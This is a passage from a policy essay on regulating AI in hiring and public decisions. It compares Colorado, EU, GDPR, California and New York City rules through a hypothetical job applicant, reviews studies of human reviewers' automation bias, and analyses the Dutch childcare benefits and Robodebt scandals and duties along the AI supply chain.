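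Even so, a presumption of some kind is reasonable, because it only requires the employer to produce evidence that the employer already has. Boyle can't find out what the recruiter was thinking, and without a presumption the attorney general would have to prove it. An employer that fails to rebut the presumption only has to treat the tool as one the law covers, and has not lost a discrimination case.

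The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, but they are not yet final. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, the adopted presumption applies if the employer reviewed a score or ranking of the person before or during the decision. A decision that went against the output now counts as evidence for the employer. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager interviews every candidate, reviews work samples and sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

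None of this has much force yet, because only the attorney general can enforce the new law and the court order in the xAI case forbids enforcement for now. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the order as barring enforcement against violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and Staney reports that the hold was still in place on December 3. If the judge ruled in March, the attorney general apparently could not penalise a violation from January, even if xAI lost.

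### The EU's list and its exception

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, so it covers Pellworth's product before any recruiter uses it. The Act lists specific purposes in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Essential services, for example, include public benefits, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car insurance. The employment entry covers targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, as well as promotion, dismissal and monitoring at work.

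Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, including because they do not materially influence the outcome. A system can qualify if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
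- performs a task that prepares for an assessment

But a system can never use the exception if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. A product that scores applicants therefore could not qualify, though software that translates applications or puts them into a standard format could. The provider judges for itself whether the exception applies, but it must document its reasons and show them to the authorities if they ask.

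The delay agreed in 2026 gives Pellworth some time to prepare. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, moved the duties for listed purposes from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, which was a practical reason to wait. But the delay also leaves Harrow's Rotterdam applicants without any of this protection for another year.

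### Decisions that AI makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives European applicants some protection. With some exceptions, people have a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right isn't limited to a list of subjects, but the word "solely" seems to make it useless whenever a person is involved at the end.

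The EU Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score, because it did not know the method.

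The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, neither company would have to give the woman an explanation. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the Court of Justice did not need to say whether a weaker link, such as a score that decides half the cases, would be enough.

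Boyle's case looks fairly strong by comparison, at least if she had applied in Rotterdam, because the only thing Harrow added to Pellworth's score was the number forty.

California chose a narrow test for how much AI must contribute. Its rules also start on January 1, 2027, and they cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that this means using the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If Harrow's recruiter does all this for the top forty applications, the rules do not cover the choice among them, but the recruiter did none of it for the other 560.

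California also exempts most small businesses. Its rules apply only to companies that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no such thresholds, and its law applies to nonprofits too. California's exemption makes sense for rules about large-scale data collection but less sense for hiring, because being rejected by a small company leaves an applicant just as unemployed as being rejected by a large one.

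### Too wide and too narrow

Texas came close to the opposite mistake with HB 1709, which covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions affecting people's access to employment. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought the bill might reach job advertisements on social media. Social networks use AI to choose who sees each advertisement, and people who never see a vacancy can't apply for it. On that reading, a café that advertised a job on a social network would have been using AI to affect access to employment.

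An impact assessment would have been an absurd burden on the café, which can't see or change the network's software. The concern behind the requirement is still reasonable, because a network could show a vacancy mostly to young men. Colorado spares the café by excluding all advertising, but this leaves the harm to other laws. The EU's approach is better because it lists systems intended to target job advertisements, which puts most of the burden on whoever supplies the targeting software. Texas eventually dropped HB 1709 and enacted a much narrower law.

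New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a definition can fail by being too narrow. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If Harrow gave the score 25% of the weight and the interview 75%, the law wouldn't cover the tool. Each employer also judges for itself how much weight it gives the score, and doesn't have to tell anyone if it concludes the law doesn't apply.

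Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). These rates are low, but they can't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law or may be outside it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". If half of the 391 used tools that the law covers, about 9% of those employers had published an audit. If only one in twenty used such tools, about 92% had. The second possibility is hard to believe, but nobody outside the companies can rule it out.

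The city's enforcement was also weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

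Better staff training would fix the helpline but not the shortage of complaints, because applicants usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice, and an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't post one. The city could improve matters cheaply by copying the EU's requirement to document an exemption. An employer that uses a scoring tool but thinks the law doesn't apply would have to record its reasons, and an inspector could ask to see them.

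### Four uses at Harrow

Suppose all five of these laws applied to Harrow in four separate cases. In the first, an AI model drafts the job advertisement. In the second, Pellworth's product ranks the applicants, but this time the recruiter also reads all 600 applications. In the third, another tool summarises the interviews. In the fourth, the ranking software rejects everyone outside the top forty, and nobody opens their applications.

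| | Drafting the advertisement | Ranking, with every application read | Summarising interviews | Rejecting automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | Presumed yes, but Harrow can rebut it | No, unless the summary judges the candidate and influences the outcome | Yes |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | No | Yes | Perhaps not, if it only prepares for an assessment | Yes |
| California | No | No, if the recruiter's review is genuine | No, if a person decides | Yes |
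| GDPR Article 22 | No | Only if Harrow draws strongly on the ranking | Probably not | Yes |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | Only if the ranking outweighs every other criterion or overrules them | No, unless it includes a score or recommendation | Yes |

Drafting a job advertisement clearly doesn't count as a consequential decision, because it doesn't decide anything about a particular person. Harrow should still check the draft, since ordinary discrimination law applies if the model writes that the job would suit a recent graduate.

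Summaries are more troublesome than the table suggests. If Boyle spends five minutes explaining how caring for her father taught her to manage emergencies, and the tool reduces this to "four-year gap", she may not get the job because of the summary, even though the tool scored nothing. Colorado's August draft treated any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, so the law could cover a tool whose summary called Boyle hesitant, but probably not one whose summary merely left out her best answer. Legislators can't do much about this without regulating every tool that takes notes, but they could at least require employers to keep the original recording or transcript for as long as an applicant can challenge the decision.

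Boyle's real case belongs in the last column, even though Harrow calls its process ranking. Harrow might try to move into the second column by having the recruiter open every application. At ten seconds each, 600 applications would take 100 minutes, which would fit into the recruiter's free afternoon. The result under California's test would depend on whether ten seconds of reading counts as analysis. Colorado's adopted rules are more useful here because, as Staney reports, they also address whether the reviewer had "the time reasonably necessary" to do the job. An investigator could check that from the software's logs.

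## Setting duties for the institutions that use AI in decisions

A law that covers Harrow Freight's screening has to set out what Harrow must do. A careful employer would decide whether to use Pellworth's product at all, assess its likely effects, test it on the kind of people it will screen, tell those people about it, keep records, have someone review its output, monitor the results, and stop using it if it fails. The EU's AI Act and Colorado's SB 26-189 each require some but not all of these steps.

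| Step | EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use it | No duty, apart from the Act's bans | No duty |
| Assess its effects | Mainly public bodies, lenders and some insurers | No duty |
| Test it | No express duty, but any input data the deployer controls must suit the purpose | No duty |
| Tell people | Tell applicants that the system is in use | Notice before use, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
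| Keep records | System logs for at least six months | Compliance records for at least three years |
| Review the output | Assign trained staff with authority to override it | On request after an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable |
| Watch the results | Monitor the system and report serious incidents | No duty |
| Stop | Suspend use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk | No duty |

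### From the purchase to the off switch

Harrow bought the product because one recruiter couldn't read 600 applications in an afternoon. It could instead have asked applicants two or three questions about the job, such as whether they could work nights, and rejected anyone who couldn't. Boyle would at least have understood a rejection on that basis. Neither law requires Harrow to consider such alternatives.

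Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover an ordinary employer like Harrow, although the GDPR probably requires Harrow to assess the risks of processing applicants' data in Rotterdam.

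The exemption for employers is hard to justify. A short assessment for one type of job might take a morning. As part of it, the employer would consider whom a preference for continuous experience would harm. It doesn't take technical knowledge to see that it would harm carers, parents and people who have been ill.

Testing is a bigger gap. Harrow can't learn much about Pellworth's product from general research on AI bias, because the findings conflict. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reviews experiments that changed only the names on applications. In one, the models favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones. In another, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women and lower ones to Black men. Some results also changed with the wording of the instructions, and in Harrow's case Pellworth wrote those.

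Harrow can run a useful test without access to the model. It could take 50 old applications, add a four-year career gap to a copy of each, and have the product score both versions. If the copies score ten points lower on average, Harrow will know, before it rejects anyone, that the product penalizes career gaps. It should score each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. This test won't show whether high scores predict good dispatchers, since Harrow never learns how the people it rejected would have done. It could get some idea by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants who scored below the cutoff.

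The AI Act requires Harrow to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. It must also tell its workers and their representatives before it uses such a system on them. In Colorado, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, an employer can meet the requirement for notice before a decision with a prominent public notice or a link on the application page. After a rejection, the employer must explain the decision and the technology's part in it, and tell the applicant how to get more information and exercise her rights. The information given after a rejection is much more useful to Boyle than the European notice, though the EU also gives people a separate right to an explanation.

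Colorado's three-year record-keeping rule is better than the EU's six-month minimum for logs, because Boyle might not suspect the software until her tenth rejection. The useful records show the score, the cutoff, the product version, and whether anyone opened the application.

After that, the AI Act requires deployers such as Harrow to follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system. If Pellworth's instructions limit the scores to hiring, Harrow couldn't use them to choose whom to lay off. Deployers that have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities. Colorado has no equivalent, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. A duty to suspend the product is of little use if Harrow no longer knows how to hire without it, so Harrow should decide in advance what result would make it stop using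 the product and who would then read the applications.

### What the law means by human oversight

Legislators rely mostly on human review. Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises the article as requiring that these people be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to "automation bias" (relying too much on a machine's output), interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

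Colorado's standard for a reviewer is fairly similar, and stricter in one respect. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which for Boyle would mean her application and not just Pellworth's summary. But she gets this review only if she asks for it after a rejection, and Harrow can refuse if a review isn't commercially reasonable.

A person can take part in a decision without providing effective oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require human involvement in each decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act focuses on whether someone can effectively supervise the system. A recruiter who approves every ranking meets a simple requirement for human involvement but protects no one. A supervisor who sees only some decisions might protect people much better by noticing a pattern and stopping the system.

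*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less frequent and less severe. The legal standards instead mostly describe the reviewer's training and powers, so Harrow could meet them all with a reviewer who never catches a mistake.

### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

One survey found that 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the university, tested how much protection such a review gives. The researchers recruited 528 people in the United States online. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Asian, Black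 or Hispanic, and these four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and helped disguise the purpose of the experiment. In some rounds, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial bias the researchers controlled.

For high-status jobs, participants working without AI favoured the white candidates about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. With a milder bias, based on tests of real models, participants favoured white candidates 75% of the time when the AI leaned towards them and 25% when it leaned towards non-white candidates. These rates were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's own preferences. Participants who called the recommendations poor still often followed them.

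The experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and because the four main candidates were equally good, participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one. A sensible person might well use a recommendation to break a tie. But 600 applications will include many near-ties, and a bias that only decides ties can still keep someone out of work. Participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were less biased, by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons, though none of those comparisons was statistically significant by itself.

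Professionals behave differently, but not reliably better. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Germany and Italy, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Participants chose between pairs of real people who had earlier done sums or played a lending game, and earned more if they chose well. One group had no AI, another had an AI that used gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that ignored them. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

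In the EU Policy Lab's study *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), participants were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. They didn't follow either very closely, choosing the preferred candidate only about 55% of the time even when the AI's grades clearly favoured that person. Yet the discriminatory AI shifted their choices against women and Italians. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The study concludes that institutions need to monitor outcomes and can't rely on individual reviewers alone.

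The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters contact suitable candidates about vacancies. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. It divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances. If the portal had contacted the AI's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.70. Among the suggestions that recruiters chose to contact, it was 0.79. When recruiters added candidates from their own searches, the combined lists reached 0.85, slightly better than the 0.81 that recruiters achieved without looking at the suggestions.

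The recruiters were professionals doing real work, but the comparison wasn't randomised. They decided when to look at the AI's suggestions, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed. Kaya also works for Jobindex, and the site hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that human review is always useless. The recruiters looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy and could search beyond the AI's list, while Harrow's recruiter read forty applications and never looked outside the list.

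### Why some reviewers do better

How often human reviewers catch an AI's mistakes depends heavily on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only if they understood the rules on which emissions count. Pellworth's treatment of Boyle is much closer to the second kind of error, because a score of 58 doesn't look wrong to a reviewer who doesn't know what makes a good dispatcher.

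Participants also accepted more of the AI's mistakes if they had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected its answer, though they wrongly "corrected" fewer good answers. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, although it was only £0.75. People who distrusted AI caught more errors. The first result suggests that Harrow may get worse reviews if it makes recruiters justify each override in writing but not each approval, and a cautious legal department could easily introduce such a rule.

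Review works much better when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students review debt cases in which the debtor hadn't responded. A randomly assigned group used an AI assistant that made a recommendation on each legal requirement and quoted the supporting passages from the court file. That group was 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the group without it, took 25.9% less time per requirement, and caught most of the AI's mistakes.

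The students had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. Court staff in Los Angeles have an average of about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements. The students' questions also had factual answers, such as the date of the last payment, which they could confirm by reading the quoted page. Pellworth's score comes with no passage that a recruiter could check.

Researchers knew about automation bias long before language models, first from aviation and later from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with help from a simulated AI that was right in the first ten cases and sometimes wrong later. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Expertise helped, but even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

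Some later results are more reassuring. In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, specialists identified most of the AI's invented details. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9%. Participants had given their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may help explain the low rates. Recruiters could also record their own judgment before seeing the AI's for a few applications each day.

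The form of the advice can also help. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people had to identify which law a piece of online content broke. Some received "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against the possible answers instead of defending one. When the AI made a plausible mistake, they were 28 percentage points more accurate than people who got a conventional recommendation with an explanation. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts made mock parole decisions. Their decisions were less biased when they had an AI's recommendations and a chart of its possible ethnic bias than when they had no AI. But the experiment was small, and the AI's recommendations were balanced by design, so the result can't show that such charts help people correct a biased system.

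Overriding recommendations more often doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 companies in which managers who more often made exceptions to a job test's recommendations tended to hire worse employees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their earlier habits, so an experiment that lasts an hour may not predict behaviour over several years.

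These results conflict less than they seem to, because reviewers do fairly well when they have time, original evidence and a question with a checkable answer, and badly when they get a score and a few minutes. A law could therefore require deployers to measure how many mistakes their reviewers catch. Harrow, for example, could add a few applications with deliberately wrong scores to the recruiter's pile each month and count how many the recruiter notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known mistakes in reviewers' training, and adds that overriding the system shouldn't hurt anyone's career. A bonus based on the number of files cleared per hour would also give a recruiter a good reason to agree with the AI.

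### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to help make 10,000 decisions a year, and 500 of its recommendations are wrong. Officials spend three minutes on every file and catch one error in five, so they find 100 errors and miss 400. Their review takes 500 hours a year, or five hours for each error they catch.

Now suppose the office can identify 1,500 files that are more likely to contain errors, perhaps because documents are missing or the score is close to the cutoff. These files contain 300 of the 500 errors. If officials check only these files, still for three minutes each, they find 60 errors in 75 hours. They find many more errors per hour this way, but miss more in total.

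The office could use the time saved to check more carefully. Suppose officials spend fifteen minutes on each of the 1,500 files, read the original documents, and catch 60% of the errors. They also give the same attention to 500 files chosen at random from the other 8,500.

| | Every file, quickly | Targeted files, quickly | Targeted and random files, carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files checked | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
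| Minutes per file | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Hours | 500 | 75 | 500 |
| Share of errors caught in checked files | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 100 | 60 | About 187 |
| Errors remaining | 400 | 440 | About 313 |

The random files add only about seven of the 187 corrections, but the office needs them to learn what its targeting misses. If officials find seven errors in 500 random files, and catch 60% of planted errors in tests, the 8,500 files outside the target group probably contain about 200 errors.

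The plan assumes that the targeting works and that extra time improves accuracy. If the 1,500 files contained fewer than about 146 of the 500 errors, reviewing them carefully would do worse than glancing quickly at every file. The evidence on extra time is mixed. In *Bias in the Loop*, accuracy had almost no simple correlation with time, but slower participants did somewhat better once the researchers accounted for other differences. In this example, the benefit would come partly from reading the original documents.

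*Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight of AI in public services depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though it didn't test the reviewers. Institutions can also hide unreliable outputs. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an AI withheld predictions that were likely to mislead clinicians and told the clinicians to decide for themselves. This reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but the clinicians missed more real problems.

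The law may discourage the better method. Once officials stop looking at 8,000 files, the decisions on those files are fully automated, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any that have significant effects. Having officials glance at every file for three minutes might avoid triggering Article 22, even though it leaves more people with wrong decisions. Legislators could remove this incentive by requiring institutions to measure their error rate whether or not a person opens each file, and by letting anyone whose file went unread ask for a full review.

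### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Targeting can itself be discriminatory. In 2013, the Dutch tax authority introduced a self-learning model that scored parents' applications for childcare allowance for the risk of error or fraud. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed high-scoring applications but, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, received no information about why the score was high.

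Investigated parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature or paying slightly too little of their own contribution, could have to repay the entire allowance, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, many of whom lost savings, jobs or homes. The model caused only part of this harm. Officials also found families through investigations of childminding agencies, and the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until 2019.

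The most obvious missing safeguard was an assessment before the system was used. Someone should have asked why citizenship belonged in a fraud score and what would happen to an innocent family that scored high. Giving reviewers the reasons for each score would also have helped, since some might have objected to the use of citizenship. Article 27 will require public bodies to do this kind of assessment for AI that decides who gets benefits, but only from December 2027.

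A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte also led the next government. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, a payment from one public body to another. The state offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

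### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler technology. From 2015, the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. It often did this by dividing the annual figure equally across 26 fortnights.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. He truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits. The calculation spreads his annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, so it records A$1,000 for every fortnight. He appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings, and the government demands some of his benefits back.

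Officials used to check discrepancies with employers before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the calculation themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In a class action settlement, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme.

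The government had no check on whether the method was lawful and accurate, and it kept using the method despite evidence of failure. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income this way didn't fit the legislation. A tribunal member ruled against the method several times in 2017. The government didn't appeal these rulings, and it went on averaging until late 2019.

The state repaid the money and added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The royal commission found in 2023 that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. A separate inquiry found that twelve current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, but it couldn't penalise those who had left. In 2025 Australia's anti-corruption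 commission decided to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it.

Neither scandal involved a frontier model, so the frontier laws would not have helped in either country. The Dutch model did one narrow task, and Robodebt used basic arithmetic. Even the AI Act probably wouldn't cover Robodebt, because it excludes simple software that only follows rules written by people. To prevent another Robodebt, legislators need to apply the duties of assessment, review and stopping to automated decisions in general.

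### Why deployers should answer, and what small ones can do

In both scandals, the institution that used the system chose its purpose, set the consequences and could have stopped using it. This is the main argument for holding deployers responsible. Harrow is in the same position on a smaller scale. Pellworth can improve the score, but it can't decide how many applications Harrow reads or offer Boyle an interview. Harrow would also have less reason to choose good software if buying it from a vendor freed Harrow from responsibility.

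The objection is that a small deployer can't test what it buys. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) finds that the maker of a general-purpose model may not give system builders enough technical information, which makes it hard for employers to oversee the finished product. Harrow can't examine Quillon's training data, and it would be silly to demand that.

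When numbers are small, a strict statistical duty would also make institutions respond to differences that could be due to chance. In the earlier example, the bias took only one of Harrow's forty places from applicants with career gaps, a loss Harrow couldn't distinguish from chance. But losing that one place lowers their selection rate from equal to everyone else's to 0.73 times as high, and a common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in discrimination cases.

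This is a good reason to have suppliers test their products on results from many customers, but it doesn't justify exempting Harrow altogether. Harrow can still run the test with 50 edited applications, keep its records, plant a few errors for the recruiter to find, and interview some people from below the cutoff. The tax authority and the Australian government can't use small size as an excuse.

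If Harrow can't tell whether Pellworth's scores are any good, it also has an option that needs no technical skill. It can use the scores only to decide which applications to read first, and have someone read them all before it rejects anyone. Reading all 600 at three minutes each would take 30 hours, which is a lot of time for a haulage company, but not unreasonable for choosing a dispatcher who may stay for ten years.

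## Dividing information duties and liability along the chain

Harrow can't judge Pellworth's scores, partly because other companies hold the evidence it needs. Quillon knows where its model tends to fail, but not that a haulage firm uses it to choose dispatchers. Harrow knows the job, the applicants and the cutoff, but has never seen a test result. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the user of an AI system. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only in use, when several firms' technologies interact.

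A disclosure rule can overcome confidentiality, but a supplier can't disclose what it doesn't know. The law therefore also needs a way for suppliers to learn of failures further down the chain.

### What the firms need to tell each other

| Direction | Information | In Boyle's case |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Known limits | Quillon warns Pellworth that the model may mark people down for career gaps |
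| Down | Test results | Pellworth shows Harrow how identical applications score with and without a gap |
| Down | Changes | Quillon gives notice before it replaces the model, so that Pellworth can test again |
| Down | Instructions | Pellworth tells Harrow to use the scores only for hiring |
| Up | Failures | Harrow reports that its edited applications scored ten points lower |
| Up | Complaints | Harrow passes on Boyle's objection, and Pellworth checks whether other customers have had the same one |

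The need for notice when a model changes is easy to overlook. Quillon runs the model on its own servers and can update it overnight. If it does, Pellworth's tests from last month apply to a version that is no longer in use.

Complaints become more useful as they are passed up the chain, because Pellworth can compare those from all its customers. But a claimant can use a failure report against the company that wrote it, so Harrow's lawyers may prefer that nobody writes one, which is a reason to make such reports compulsory.

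### What Quillon must disclose in the EU

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the firms that build products on them. This documentation covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers must give more detailed documentation only to the authorities, on request, including the reasons for the main design choices and the methods used to detect bias in the data, which Pellworth would want to see.

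Punzi and colleagues examined what this means for recruitment products. Working with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they broke the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Pellworth could answer many of the questions itself. For example, it could remove parts of a CV one at a time and rescore it to find out which parts affect the score. It would need Quillon's help with others, such as whether Pellworth can see the whole computation behind a score and whether a model update could introduce errors. Pellworth still lacks information such as a detailed specification of the model and of how Quillon trained it, yet it remains legally responsible for showing that its product complies.

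Their analysis shows that developers may refuse to answer, but it can't show how often they do, because it rests mainly on the legal texts and one imagined product. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a standard documentation form, but the code is voluntary and the form largely follows the same two lists.

Article 25(4) of the Act also requires the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs. Punzi and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office may recommend model terms for these agreements but has not yet published any. Until it does, Pellworth will probably sign whatever terms Quillon offers. A simpler improvement would be to give builders the information about bias detection that authorities can already demand. Quillon could describe its tests and their results without handing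 over its data or weights.

The rules for passing information up the chain have more gaps. When the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, Harrow will have to tell Pellworth about serious incidents, and Pellworth will have to monitor its product after sale. Pellworth can also complain to the AI Office if Quillon breaks the rules for developers. But the Act places no general duty on Pellworth to report a faulty model to Quillon, or on Quillon to investigate a report it receives.

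### When a customer becomes a provider

A firm can take on a supplier's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

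Harrow would become a provider if it offered Pellworth's product under the name "Harrow Match". Moving the cutoff from forty to fifty would not make Harrow a provider if Pellworth had allowed for that change. A modification is "substantial" if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment of the system and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Pellworth can therefore give its customers more freedom by assessing a range of settings in advance.

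When another party becomes the provider of a system, the original provider no longer has that role for the system but must cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppose a manager at Harrow uses a general office assistant to rank applicants, and one sentence in the assistant's terms forbids this. Harrow then has all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to carry them out. This is a reasonable penalty for ignoring the terms, but it does not help the applicants.

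General-purpose models have a separate test. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a firm that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The threshold is indicative, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

Suppose Pellworth fine-tunes Quillon's model on 200 million tokens of job applications. The model has 400 billion parameters, so this takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^8), or 4.8 × 10^20 operations. Quillon's total was 1.056 × 10^26. The line is a third of that, 3.52 × 10^25, which is more than 70,000 times what Pellworth used. If Pellworth couldn't find out or estimate Quillon's total, it would use a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24, and would still be far below it.

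The test spares thousands of small firms from writing documentation for models they barely changed. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. A small amount of training on a company's past hiring decisions could teach a model the prejudices behind them. This weakness matters less for Pellworth, which is responsible for its screening product anyway. It matters more when someone downloads a model, uses a little fine-tuning to remove its safeguards, and republishes it without building a product.

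### What a claimant has to prove

Someone harmed by an AI system can usually choose among four kinds of claim, each of which requires proving different things. The details vary by country and by American state.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Boyle's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Courts rarely compensate purely financial losses |
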